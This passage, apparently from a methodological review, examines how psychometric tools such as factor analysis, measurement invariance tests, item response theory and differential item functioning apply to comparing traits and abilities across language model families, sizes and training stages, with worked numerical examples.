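The researchers created nearly all the differences between copies themselves, and they used the same example answers for each model. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 tends to write narcissistic answers that also sound reckless, three models trained to imitate those answers will become both narcissistic and reckless. The two traits will load on one factor in all three models, even if they were unrelated in every model before training.

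Hunter and colleagues tried to prevent this. They had the judge score every example answer on all the other traits, then replaced questions whose answers differed too much on more than one unintended trait with versions rewritten by a model. This should help, though an answer could still show one unintended trait. They acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the effects of the examples from properties of the models.

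In an experiment from an earlier stage of the project, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers by three other models, without asking for any particular trait. Llama's traits tended to shift toward those of the model that had written the answers. The correlation between Llama's shifts and that model's differences from Llama was .90 for Qwen3-8B and .71 for GPT-4.1-mini. For a Nemotron model it was .38, which is no better than chance.

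Copies trained with reinforcement learning are less exposed to this problem because they learn from their own answers. Finding the same three factors in those copies alone would be better evidence that the factors belong to the models. But each model has only 22 or 23 such copies, which is few for 19 traits. Alternatively, the researchers could have a different model write the examples for each of the three groups. Similar factors would then be harder to attribute to the text.

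The judge, GPT-5.6-luna, is another shared influence because it scored all the answers and supplied the reward in reinforcement learning. Each trait has its own test questions, so the judge can't create a correlation by giving one answer similar ratings on two traits. A style that runs through all of a model's answers could still create one. For example, if an alteration makes a model boastful, and the judge treats boasting as a sign of both narcissism and power-seeking, the two scores will rise together in any model.

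Hunter and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 rescore 1,200 answers, and the two judges' ratings correlated at .92 overall and between .69 and .95 for individual traits. The scores are therefore not specific to one judge, but both judges are language models and could share associations. The researchers only spot-checked the scores against human ratings.

Factor analysis also hides asymmetries between traits, because a correlation is the same in both directions. Fine-tuning for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by .59, as one might expect from human personality research, but fine-tuning for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only .08. Fine-tuning for cooperation lowered agreeableness by .52, although cooperative people tend to be agreeable. Raising one trait on a factor will therefore not necessarily raise the others.

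### Metric and scalar invariance

The study gives fairly good support for something close to configural invariance, since most traits are tied to the same factors in all three models. It does not fully test even that level. Hunter and colleagues did not fit a confirmatory model, and Nemotron may have a different number of factors. They also did not test metric, scalar or strict invariance, and their data preparation prevents testing metric or scalar invariance with the published loadings.

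The researchers scaled each trait separately within each model, which is an obstacle to testing metric invariance. Suppose an alteration raises the average logit for caring about the user by .6 in Nemotron and by .3 in the base Qwen model. If the standard deviations are 2 and 1 respectively, both changes become .3 standard deviations. The factor analysis then uses correlations, which standardise the scores again. A trait could therefore respond twice as strongly to the latent variable in one model and still have the same standardised loading in both.

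Standardisation can also make loadings look different even when metric invariance holds. The post-trained Qwen group lacks several of the copies with raised agreeableness, so it may vary less on that factor. If so, noise makes up a larger share of each score, and the standardised loadings fall even if the unstandardised ones are equal.

The obstacle to testing scalar invariance is that the researchers removed the average scores, subtracting first the unaltered model's score and then each method's average shift. This suits a study of how traits change together, but it sets both the unaltered base model and the unaltered post-trained model to zero, which erases any gap between them. The gap is lost whether the post-trained model really shows more care for the user or the judge only gives higher scores to its polished style.

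The original ratings would allow a better test. A researcher could score every model on the same logit scale, keep the averages, and run a multi-group CFA on a few traits from one factor, such as agreeableness, caring about the user and punitiveness. Using only the methods applied to all three models would leave 48 to 53 copies of each, a small sample even for a few traits. Adding the few-shot copies would give 66 for the post-trained Qwen model and 75 for the base model, so comparing the training stages would be closer to feasible.

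This study has only one pair of training stages and one model from outside the Qwen family, so testing more copies of these three models would not show whether the results apply to others. Fischer and Karl recommend comparing more than two groups, because a difference between two groups can have many explanations even when the measurement is sound. If Nemotron's fourth factor is real, it could come from Nvidia's training methods or from the model's size, and we can't tell which from a single model.

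### Trait adapters in six models

*Persona Cartography* (2026) covers more families and sizes but provides less evidence about factors. It trained adapters, small sets of changes to a model's weights, to strengthen or weaken each of the Big Five traits in six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In all six, increasing an adapter's strength moved its target trait mostly in one direction. The evidence is broadest for Llama-3.1-8B, where a judge model also scored written answers. For the other five models, the trait results come mainly from multiple-choice questions.

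A steady rise in each model suggests that the loading has the expected sign in each. It can't show that the loadings are equal, because the same strength setting may change the trait itself by different amounts in different models.

The project also looked for factors without starting from the Big Five. Llama-3.1-8B took part in 2,500 simulated conversations and answered a 72-item questionnaire after each one. The answers produced four factors, which *Persona Cartography* calls tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. These factors reappeared only partially in other models. Because they are based on differences between conversations, they describe how one model's manner varies with the situation, so they can differ from Hunter and colleagues' three factors without contradicting them.

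The adapters also provide a little evidence about training stages. The researchers averaged the weights of the base and post-trained versions in different proportions and added the adapters to each mixture. The adapters still worked in a mixture only a quarter of the way from base to post-trained. The effect weakened closer to the base model, which could mean that the adapters no longer changed the trait or that the model no longer answered multiple-choice questions properly.

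## Ability tests: items and factors that behave differently across models

The trait scores in the previous section depend on a judge model's ratings of each answer. Ability test questions have correct answers, so researchers can score them without a judge and collect right-or-wrong records from hundreds of models. Psychologists have long used such records from human examinees to find questions that work differently in two groups, and the same methods apply to language models.

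### Item response theory and DIF

Item response theory describes how the chance of a correct answer depends on the respondent's ability and on the properties of the item. In the two-parameter model it is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the respondent's ability, and b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination a is how sharply the chance rises around that point. The one-parameter or Rasch model gives every item the same discrimination, and a three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of success to account for guessing on multiple-choice items. Since a(θ − b) = aθ − ab, the discrimination a corresponds to the loading in the factor model, and −ab corresponds to the intercept.

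A model with ability θ = 0 has a 50% chance of correctly answering an item with discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = 0. If the item's difficulty is 1.14 in another group, a model of the same ability in that group has a chance of 1 / (1 + e^1.14), or about 24%. Psychologists call this uniform DIF, because the item is harder for the second group at every level of ability. Such shifts are measured in logits, the units of the logarithm of the odds of success.

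In non-uniform DIF, the item's discrimination differs between groups, so the size and even the direction of the gap can change with ability. Suppose the difficulty b is 0 in both groups, but the discrimination a is 1 in the first group and 2 in the second. At θ = 1 the chances of success are 73% in the first group and 88% in the second, and at θ = −1 they are 27% and 12%. The item favours the second group among strong models and the first group among weak ones.

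As in the factor model, the data alone can't distinguish a weaker group from items that are harder for that group, so researchers put the two groups on one scale using anchor items assumed to be equally difficult for both. If a developer has trained its models on a few leaked test questions, those questions will show DIF relative to clean anchors, but if the whole test has leaked, the models will simply look more able.

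A Mantel–Haenszel test compares respondents who have similar scores on the rest of the test. Suppose 40 models from each of two families answer an item, and a researcher divides them into low and high scorers:

| Score on the other items | Family A, right | Family A, wrong | Family B, right | Family B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| High | 15 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Among the low scorers, family A's odds of success are 1 and family B's are 1/3, a ratio of 3. The ratio among the high scorers is also 3. The test combines the rows, weighting each by its number of models:

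(10 × 15/40 + 15 × 10/40) / (10 × 5/40 + 5 × 10/40) = 3

Under the Rasch model, the difference in the item's difficulty between the two families is roughly the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. If the results among the high scorers were reversed, with 10 right answers in family A and 15 in family B, the combined ratio would be exactly 1, and the test would not detect the non-uniform DIF.

The logistic regression that Fischer and Karl describe can detect both kinds:

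log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃SG

S is the total score, and G is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. A nonzero β₃ indicates non-uniform DIF. If β₃ is zero, a nonzero β₂ indicates uniform DIF.

### Translated tests answered by the same models

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested for DIF between language versions of a test rather than between model families. The same pool of about 100 instruction-tuned models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, answered every version. The tests were MGSM (250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages) and Global MMLU (400 knowledge questions in seven languages).

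Dhar and colleagues fitted a one-parameter model to each language separately. Their anchors were the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. They then tested the remaining items against English.

| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested items with significant DIF | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
| Average size of the shift in difficulty | 1.14 logits | 1.50 logits |

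The average shift on MGSM, which the worked example uses, is enough to lower a model's chance of answering correctly from 50% to 24%. On MMLU, 69% of the tested items show DIF in Swahili, which raises the average considerably. The average for the other five languages is 24%. These percentages exclude the anchors, which the researchers had picked because they were stable in the same data. If none of the 63 MGSM anchors has DIF, 36% of the items in the whole test are affected.

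The significance tests are also too lenient, because many small open models are fine-tuned from the same few base models. If 100 of them provided only as much information as 20 independent models, the true standard errors would be more than twice as large, and some of the flagged items would no longer be significant.

The results also conflict on which subjects are most stable under translation. Dhar and colleagues recommend science and technology questions as more stable because their difficulty rankings agree better across languages. Yet these questions had the highest rate of DIF of the six MMLU domains, at 45.1%, while the humanities had the lowest, at 23.5%, possibly because a ranking ignores the size of a shift. If the difficulties in a subject are widely spread, an item can become a logit harder without overtaking many others. The DIF rate is more relevant for comparing scores between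 languages.

Dhar and colleagues tested only difficulty item by item, because they had no items with stable discriminations to serve as anchors. The percentages therefore cover only uniform DIF. Discrimination seems to be much less stable than difficulty. On MGSM, the discriminations of the same items in two languages correlated at only .10 on average. Poor estimates can't explain this, because discriminations from two halves of the model pool correlated at .61 within a language. That implies a reliability of about .76 for the full pool and a true correlation between languages of about .14. How well a question separates strong models from weak ones therefore depends heavily on its language, which in factor terms is a failure of metric invariance.

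None of this shows whether an English question works the same way in Qwen and Llama models. Testing that would take many models from each family. With 25 independent models per family and typical items, the difference between an item's difficulties in the two families has a standard error of about .63, so even a shift of 1.14 would just miss significance. With 100 per family, the standard error is about .32, and the same shift would be clearly significant.

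### Item difficulty in humans and models

*Psychometric Alignment* (He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues, 2024) estimated the difficulty of each item separately for humans and for language models, then correlated the two sets of estimates. In a simulation with 50 items and 200 respondents per group, DIF lowered this correlation from an average of .95 when no items had it to .81 when 10 did and .37 when all 50 did.

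The comparison can show differences that do not appear in total scores. He-Yueya and colleagues took 150 pupils' answers to 50 mathematics questions and shuffled each pupil's right and wrong answers among the questions. Every pupil's total score stayed the same, but question difficulties based on the shuffled answers correlated with the original difficulties at only .07.

Ten open models each answered the same questions 15 times. Unlike the pool in the translation study, this one mixed base and post-trained models from several families. Item difficulties estimated from the models' answers correlated poorly with the pupils', whereas those from two samples of pupils correlated at .93. The match improved when models answered as pupils of particular ages and backgrounds, but the best correlation was only about .58. Larger models often matched the human difficulties less closely. Llama-3-8B came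 closer than the 70-billion-parameter version in mathematics and in a language-learning test, but not in a test of young children's vocabulary.

Size therefore affects which questions are hard for a model when it plays a pupil, though the study did not test for DIF between small and large models. Like φ, the correlation with humans doesn't show how similar two models are to each other or which items differ, and it doesn't depend on the spread of the difficulties.

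### Models with equal scores and different correct answers

A DIF test needs groups that the researcher has named in advance. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, used a method that can find differences without them. Their data come from 1,348 models on a public leaderboard, each scored on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The latent-space model gives every language model and every item a position on a two-dimensional map, and the log-odds of a correct answer are

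log(P / (1 − P)) = θ + β − d

Here θ is the language model's overall performance, β is the item's easiness, and d is the distance between the two on the map. Suppose two models both have θ = 1 and an item has β = 0. If the item lies .5 from the first model and 2 from the second, the first has a 62% chance of answering correctly and the second has a 27% chance. The distance makes an item's difficulty depend on the model. If one family's models all lay close to an item and another family's lay far away, the item would show DIF between the families.

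Luo and colleagues do not report whether families cluster. They coloured the models on the map by overall accuracy and concentrated on the items, which turned out to group by their correct answer. In a navigation task, for example, the 145 items with the answer "No" lie apart from the 105 with the answer "Yes". The records for another task, Web of Lies, show why such groups form:

| Model | Correct when the answer is "Yes" | Correct when the answer is "No" | Overall accuracy |
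|---|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 122 of 122 | 0 of 128 | 49% |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0 of 122 | 128 of 128 | 51% |
| calme | 111 of 122 | 118 of 128 | 92% |

The first two models' results match those of respondents who give the same answer to every item. Their overall accuracy is almost equal, but on any single item one is right and the other wrong. This is the ability-test version of the response bias that Meyer and colleagues found in personality inventories. A balanced answer key hides the bias in the total score, as balanced keying does in a questionnaire.

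Post-training may be enough to produce such a difference. Two versions of Mistral 7B, which judging by their names had the same supervised fine-tuning but different preference training, answered 109 and 113 of 250 questions correctly in a task about humorous names. One was about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other about 35 points better when it was C. Luo and colleagues chose this pair from a very large pool as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

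The scoring method also affects how items group. In a separate experiment with 17 models, items grouped more strongly by correct answer when the researchers compared the probabilities of the option labels, such as "(B)", than when they compared those of the full option texts after the same prompt. A preference for particular letters does not fully explain the grouping. When the researchers reassigned the labels, with one model added, the models kept the same option in 57% of cases and the same label in only 19%. Each option stayed in the same place in the list, so the models may have been following either its content or its position.

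Luo and colleagues then added a term to the equation to capture each model's tendency to do better on items with a particular correct answer, and ranked the models with and without its contribution. When they left it out, a model based on Phi-3 fell from 396th to 814th and a DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th, although the two models' total scores differed by only 14 correct answers. Across all 1,348 models, the typical change was 61 places.

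Removing the answer term may not improve the ranking. In the experiment with 17 models, the plain ranking from label scoring correlated at .98 with the ranking from scoring the option texts without labels. The correlation fell to .88 after the researchers estimated and removed the label effects. A model that does badly whenever the answer is "No" may tend to say "Yes" regardless of the question, in which case removing the difference corrects its score. But the model may instead be poor at spotting contradictions, and the removal would then discard part of the ability being measured. Researchers have to make the same choice about whether to remove the difference for any item that shows DIF.

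### One general factor and the range of ability

Researchers can also treat each benchmark as a single item and look for factors across models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) did this for 156 models and ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and all loadings exceeded .76. Models that do well on one of these benchmarks therefore usually do well on the others, though a loading of .76 leaves 42% of a benchmark's variance unexplained.

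The analysis pooled all the models and did not test whether the loadings or intercepts were equal across families or sizes. The factor also depends on the choice of tests. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models an image version of Raven's matrices, in which the respondent completes an abstract pattern, and the models' scores correlated at only .09 with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks.

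They also checked whether the same conditions were hard for each model as for humans across three neuropsychological tests. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the correlations with humans were .72 and .79, about as high as between two humans. For the other eight models, they were near zero or negative. So different tasks can be hard for models that share a general factor on standard benchmarks. Each correlation seems to be based on only about ten conditions, so the individual values are imprecise.

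The share of variance that a general factor explains is easy to mistake for a measure of invariance, but it depends on how much the models in the sample differ in ability. Suppose each of five benchmark scores is the sum of a general ability and an unrelated specific part with a variance of 1. If the variance of the general ability is 4, any two benchmarks correlate at 4/5 = .80. With K tests that all correlate at r, the first component explains

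(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

of the variance, in this case 84%. In a sample of more similar models, with an ability variance of 1, the correlation is .50 and the share is 60%. The raw loadings and intercepts are the same in both samples, so full invariance holds even though the general factor looks much weaker.

This matters for *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which reports that the general factor weakens over successive generations of models. The figures below are for five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming.

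| Models | Number | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| All with complete data | 19 | 90% |
| All, after removing the trend with release date | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

With one fewer benchmark, the share was 92% in the first period, 80% in the second and 64% among four models released later, though four models are too few for a statistical test. Krakauer attributes the fall from 92% to 77% to developers specialising in different directions. A narrower range of ability could also explain the fall. The average benchmark score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and scores closer to the ceiling have less room to differ.

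Chance is another possible explanation. By the formula above, a share of 77% corresponds to an average correlation of .71, and 92% to one of .90. A single correlation of .71 based on seven models has a 95% interval from −.09 to .95. Averaging ten correlations reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but all ten come from the same seven models. Krakauer also found no statistically reliable second component in either period, so the evidence for specialisation is weak.

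The evidence that the loadings changed is weaker still. Krakauer added the models in order of release and measured how far the general factor rotated at each step. Krakauer emphasizes the largest rotation, 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 was added, as a change in what general intelligence means for these models. Since φ is a cosine, a rotation of 6.4 degrees is a φ of .994, far above the .95 threshold for equivalent factors. The high φ doesn't establish that the loadings are stable either, because each step compares almost the same set of models, as in Contreras's refits.

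The trend with release date is only one source of the general factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in leaderboard scores mostly reflects the number of parameters. Kearns proposes a model in which size influences several capabilities, which then influence the scores. This model fitted better than an ordinary factor model after a penalty for complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared in it.

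Whether the original factor was an artefact depends on what it is used for. If larger models really are better at almost everything, a factor that tracks size can still describe a general ability and help in choosing between a small model and a large one. It is less informative about two models of the same size. Invariance requires that small and large models with the same ability have the same chance of answering each item correctly, and this can't be determined from whether there is a dominant factor.

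### A DIF test for trait items

None of the trait and value studies in the earlier sections tests items for DIF between model families, sizes or training stages. The methods carry over with one change, because ratings have more than two categories. For a five-point item, the chance of an answer of k or higher is

P(x ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − bₖ)))

with a separate threshold bₖ for each k from 2 to 5. The item shows DIF if a or any of the thresholds differs between groups.

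For the caution scale, a researcher could compare a base model with its post-trained version in the following steps:

1. Make several hundred altered copies of each version that differ in caution, using the same alterations for both, and have every copy answer every item.
2. Recode the reverse-keyed items and calculate each copy's average on a set of anchor items, half of them reverse-keyed.
3. For each remaining item, predict the rating from the anchor score with an ordinal logistic regression. Then add the version, and then the interaction between version and score, and check whether each addition improves the prediction.
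4. Correct for the number of items tested, and compare the two versions' average caution with and without the flagged items.

Suppose the item "I check a claim before I repeat it" has a version coefficient of .8 and no interaction. If a base copy has a 50% chance of answering 4 or 5, a post-trained copy with the same anchor score would have a 69% chance. If removing such items largely eliminates the average difference in caution, that difference came mostly from the items working differently in the two versions.

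The logarithm of the parameter count can replace G in the regression to test for differences by size, so the models don't need to be divided into size groups. Zierahn and colleagues' 244 models would be a reasonable sample, provided that the standard errors account for correlation among models from the same family.

Anchor items are less secure in a trait test than in an ability test, because trait items have no correct answer. Many DIF analyses start by matching respondents on total score, then drop the items that show DIF and repeat until the set is stable. This can go wrong when the groups differ in response bias. If 14 of 20 items are forward-keyed and post-training increases agreement with everything, the total score rises with the bias. The six reverse-keyed items then deviate most from the total, so the procedure tends to discard them first. The remaining 14 items are consistent with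 each other and show no DIF, but their average measures both caution and readiness to agree. Choosing an anchor set in advance, with equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items, avoids this. A uniform bias then cancels out of the anchor score and appears as DIF in the other items, in one direction for forward-keyed items and in the opposite direction for recoded reverse-keyed items.

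## Whether comparisons between models require invariance

No study described so far established scalar invariance between language models. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some hold that two groups' scores can't be compared until someone has shown that the test works the same way in both. Critics of this strict view, mostly in cross-cultural research, answer that few questionnaires meet this standard and that many comparisons are sound anyway.

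### The strict argument

In their 2026 position paper, Sühr and colleagues argue against reading AI scores on human tests as levels of human traits. Their argument has four steps:

1. A comparison between two groups is valid only if the test measures the same attribute equally well in both.
2. Researchers have to demonstrate this for each new population, because a test's loadings and intercepts come from the population on which its designers calibrated it.
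3. Nobody has demonstrated it for human tests given to language models, and the available evidence points the other way.
4. A model's score therefore can't be read as its level of the human trait.

The first step is too strong. Suppose model B scores .6 higher than model A on a caution scale, the loadings are .8 in both, and a researcher has good reason to think that the average intercepts differ by no more than .2 in either direction. The difference in caution then lies between (.6 − .2) / .8 = .5 and (.6 + .2) / .8 = 1.0. Scalar invariance may well fail here, but model B is still more cautious. A comparison needs a limit on how much the intercepts can differ, and exact invariance is the special case in which that limit is zero.

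The second step is more convincing, because a model can easily produce scores that look human. Average human scores on the Big Five Inventory-2 lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale, and a model that gives the same answer to every item of a balanced scale scores exactly 3. The third step rests partly on GPT-4's weak loading on one open-mindedness item and partly on the failed factor structures of 2023. That evidence is old and comes from few models. It justifies not interpreting models' scores the way we interpret human scores, but it doesn't justify the stronger claim that models have no such traits, a claim Sühr and colleagues don't make.

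The first two steps aren't specific to humans, so they also apply to comparisons between two models. Sühr and colleagues agree that invariance between language models "cannot be taken for granted". The third step doesn't apply, because a scale could fail to measure human caution in any model and still measure some other disposition equally well in two of them. Failed comparisons with humans therefore don't settle whether models are comparable with each other. The argument also applies to questionnaires written for models.

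Sühr and colleagues exempt leaderboards that rank models by their performance on a dataset. They cite image-recognition research in which models kept their ranking when researchers rebuilt the test sets, although their accuracy changed. But they say such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, which excludes most comparisons between developers. The exemption also covers only performance on the test, so it does not extend to a ranking of models by caution, which is a claim about a construct. Such a ranking will be wrong whenever the items shift between models by more than the models differ in caution.

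### The case from cross-cultural research

Social scientists who compare values across countries have argued for a decade about whether such comparisons require invariance. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that methodologists misread failed invariance tests as proof that people in different cultures understand the items differently. They attribute much of the failure to the arithmetic of closed scales, where answers have less room to vary when a group's average is near either end.

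On a scale from 1 to 5, an item with a mean of μ has a variance of at most (μ − 1)(5 − μ). If a group of base models averages 3, the maximum variance is 4, a standard deviation of 2. If their post-trained versions average 4.8, the maximum is .76, a standard deviation of .87. Items near the ceiling can covary only weakly, however the respondents interpret them. If every item were equally close to the ceiling, the multi-group model could represent this as a smaller trait variance. If some items average 4.8 and others 4.0, their loadings shrink by different amounts and metric invariance fails.

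This could easily happen with post-trained models, which often score near the desirable end of a scale. But even if a ceiling explains the failed test, the averages are still distorted, because a ceiling compresses differences between groups. A gap of .3 near the end of the scale may reflect a larger difference in the trait than the same gap in the middle. If the ceiling is the only problem, the order of the groups is more trustworthy than the distances between them, because a ceiling usually preserves order.

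Welzel and colleagues also report that non-invariance did not affect how the scores related to other variables. *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016) had already proposed such "external linkage", rather than agreement among the items, as the main criterion of validity. By this criterion, a country's score for a set of values is useful if it predicts what the theory says it should, even if the items do not agree with one another.

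In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reject both the statistics and the concepts behind this case. One of their objections is to treating values as formative rather than reflective, as Welzel and colleagues do. In a reflective measure, a trait causes the answers, so the items should correlate. In a formative measure, the researcher defines the score as a combination of the items, as economists do with a price index, and the items need not correlate. Meuleman and colleagues argue that Welzel and colleagues don't give enough theoretical reason for their choice or discuss how much harder it makes validation.

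The formative reading would suit some comparisons between models. A developer could define a caution index as the average of how often a model checks claims and how often it declines to guess. A model with rates of 80% and 20% would score 50%, and so would a model with the rates reversed. The index is a legitimate summary, but nobody could use it to predict how either model will behave in a third situation, and choosing different behaviours would give a different ranking. Most people who call a model cautious mean that it has a disposition that explains its behaviour, which is the reflective reading.

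The dispute over outside criteria matters more. Yang and Ma summarise Meuleman and colleagues as warning that non-invariance can distort means, rankings and associations, including those meant to validate the scale, in ways that look like real group differences. Poortinga and co-authors, in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, support this with two simulations and earlier research on intelligence and response styles. They agree that factor models can mislead when the data violate their assumptions, but show that an expected association may still contain bias. *Against the Mainstream*, the rejoinder by Welzel's side, adds a mathematical proof that mean differences on closed scales produce non-invariance, but the proof doesn't answer the objection that associations with outside criteria can also be biased.

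If post-training adds .5 to every caution score, the correlation between caution and refusals stays the same within the base models and within the post-trained models, so it can't reveal the error in comparing the two groups. If the outside variable is another questionnaire, a tendency to agree with items on both can create the expected correlation by itself. An outside criterion is therefore useful only if researchers score it differently from the questionnaire and check whether equal questionnaire scores go with equal behaviour in both groups.

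Existing questionnaires for language models do badly by Welzel and colleagues' own standard, which is how well scores relate to outside criteria. Contreras found that self-reports predict behaviour poorly, as did Han and colleagues. Researchers who use outside criteria in place of invariance need to supply those criteria, and so far there are few.

### Rankings without a measurement

A common compromise is to interpret scores only as a ranking. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) does this for scales that generalise poorly. In a rough check across world regions, the median correlation was .91 for anti-elite sentiment but only .28 for social liberalism, and the paper recommends treating countries' positions on social liberalism "as an ordering rather than a measurement". Even the ordering seems doubtful with a correlation that low, because items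 that shift by different amounts in different countries can change the countries' ranks as well as the distances between them.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) applies the compromise to language models. The benchmark presents 225 short scenarios, each with two acceptable courses of action that express opposite values, such as obedience and personal autonomy. A model's score is the share of its choices that favor one of the two values. The researchers tested 20 models and checked whether the models' ranking stayed similar across topics, decision roles, two languages and two temperatures. The ranking was more stable than expected by chance in every case, although the scores sometimes moved by more than 20% of the scale.

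Didenko and colleagues cite the dispute to explain why they don't require scalar invariance. Welzel, who created the survey index behind one of their two axes, rejects the requirement, and the index doesn't meet it. *The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) found that the index's measurement model is misspecified, and according to Didenko and colleagues, only its questions about reproductive and sexual choice work the same way across countries. But a flaw in the human index doesn't make the new scores comparable. Welzel's argument also relies on outside criteria instead of invariance, and GYROval has none. Its developers acknowledge this and claim only that the order is stable.

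A consistent bias toward one answer position can produce a stable ranking of models. The options always appeared in the same sequence, and the counted answer was the second option in 129 of the 141 scenarios where a word-based check could locate it. Suppose two models have no values, and one picks the second option half the time while the other picks it 60% of the time. On those 141 scenarios they would score .50 and .58. The gap would reappear for every topic and role, so the ranking would look stable. A pilot found no substantial effect of option order, but its records don't include the sample or the size of the effect, and the researchers plan a run with both orders.

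Rankings can be "more stable than chance" and still change a lot. Didenko and colleagues measure agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. Without ties, the average rank correlation between k rankings is (kW − 1) / (k − 1). They mention an earlier study of nine models in five settings with an average W of .66, which corresponds to a correlation of about .58. At that level of agreement, the difference between the top and bottom of a ranking may be meaningful, but differences between neighbouring places are not.

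### Different claims need different evidence

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) argues that the evidence a study needs depends on how it uses the model. Lin distinguishes using a model as a tool, characterising its behaviour, simulating people with it, and using it to explain human thinking. In this order, each use requires all the evidence of the one before and more. A researcher who uses a model to classify texts needs evidence of accuracy and reliability. One who calls a model anxious also needs evidence that the scores reflect something like anxiety in the model and that the result doesn't come from the prompt. Lin calls the framework "dual" because it combines evidence about what scores mean with the usual safeguards of experiments, such as not counting 1,000 outputs from one model as 1,000 participants.

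Low reliability limits every later step because it weakens correlations. A questionnaire with a reliability of .40 can correlate at no more than √.40 = .63 even with a perfectly measured behaviour. Lin notes that the reliability of many language model scores falls well below the human standard of .70 to .90.

Applied to a comparison between two models, the principle gives roughly the following.

| Claim about models A and B | Evidence it needs |
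|---|---|
| B's average on this questionnaire is higher | The gap survives repeated runs, reordered options and rewording |
| B declines more requests of a certain kind | A count of refusals on a fair sample of such requests |
| B is more cautious | Items that reflect caution in both models, a limit on how far they shift, and a link to cautious behaviour in both |
| B portrays a human population more accurately | Answers from that population, and a match that survives changes to the prompt |

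Only the third claim needs something close to scalar invariance. Readers tend to draw that claim from a table of personality scores, even when the researchers meant the first.

### Partial invariance, approximate invariance and alignment

Several statistical methods can compare means when some items shift, but they rest on different assumptions about the shifts, which can affect the result. Suppose a five-item caution scale has loadings of .8 in both the base and post-trained versions of a model, and the post-trained version has a mean .4 higher on four items and 1.4 higher on the fifth. If a researcher treats the fifth item like the others, the average gap across all five is .6 and the estimated difference in caution is .6 / .8 = .75.

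Under partial invariance, with the first four items as anchors, the estimate drops to .4 / .8 = .50. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) recommends this kind of correction, comparing estimated factor means instead of raw averages, for a scale that failed full scalar invariance across countries and income groups. The method assumes that the anchors are invariant. If post-training had lowered agreement with the first four items and only the fifth were invariant, the true difference would be 1.4 / .8 = 1.75, and the data would look the same.

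Partial invariance can work with only two models, as long as each supplies several hundred respondents, such as altered copies of the model. With more models, the anchor items can differ from pair to pair. For example, the anchors might be items 1 to 4 for models A and B but items 2 to 5 for models A and C, so the two comparisons would not use quite the same scale.

Approximate invariance lets every item shift a little, so no item has to be a perfect anchor. In the usual Bayesian version, the researcher states in advance that the shifts are probably close to zero, for instance with a standard deviation of .1. Item gaps of .30, .35, .40, .45 and .50 fit this assumption well. The estimate is their average divided by the loading, which gives .50, and the remaining shifts range from −.1 to +.1.

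The same assumption gives the amount of uncertainty that the items add. If five shifts are independent with a standard deviation of .1, they add a standard error of .1 / (√5 × .8) = .06 to the estimated difference, and more respondents don't reduce it. With a standard deviation of .3, the added standard error is .17. The method can be used with few respondents, but the result then depends heavily on the assumed size of the shifts. The method also assumes that the shifts average to zero, which would be false if agreement increased generally on a scale without balanced keying.

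Alignment optimisation instead estimates the group means that leave most items with almost no shift and a few with large ones. A common version minimises a sum of terms close to the square roots of the absolute shifts. In the first example, a difference of .50 leaves shifts of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1.0, and the square roots of their absolute values add up to 1. A difference of .75 leaves four shifts of −.2 and one of .8, and the square roots add up to 2.68. Alignment therefore gives .50, as partial invariance does, but nobody has to name the anchors. Both methods give the wrong difference when most of the items share a bias.

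The alignment method is more useful with many groups. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* recommends it, along with the Bayesian method, for large and very heterogeneous surveys. The equivalent for language models would be 20 models with several hundred altered copies of each. None of the three methods can compare individual models in a panel of 20 with one set of answers each, because loadings can't be estimated from a single row of data.

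### Predicting a behaviour without naming a trait

Researchers can also compare models on a specific behavior, without estimating a latent trait. If a company wants to know which of two models more often invents an answer instead of admitting ignorance, it can give both the same 400 unanswerable questions and count the invented answers. If the rates are 60% and 50%, the difference of 10 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 17 points. This method works with just two models. It assumes only that the 400 questions resemble those the models will receive in use, and its conclusion doesn't extend to other kinds of caution.

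A questionnaire can still help if the behaviour is hard to observe directly, but its scores have to predict that behaviour in each group. A caution score of 4 might go with inventing answers to 30% of the questions a model cannot answer among base models, and 50% among post-trained ones. A researcher could use a separate equation for each group without testing whether the items mean the same thing in both. Estimating those equations requires many models or many altered copies, and testing them requires models that were not used to estimate them.

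### A study of base and post-trained versions

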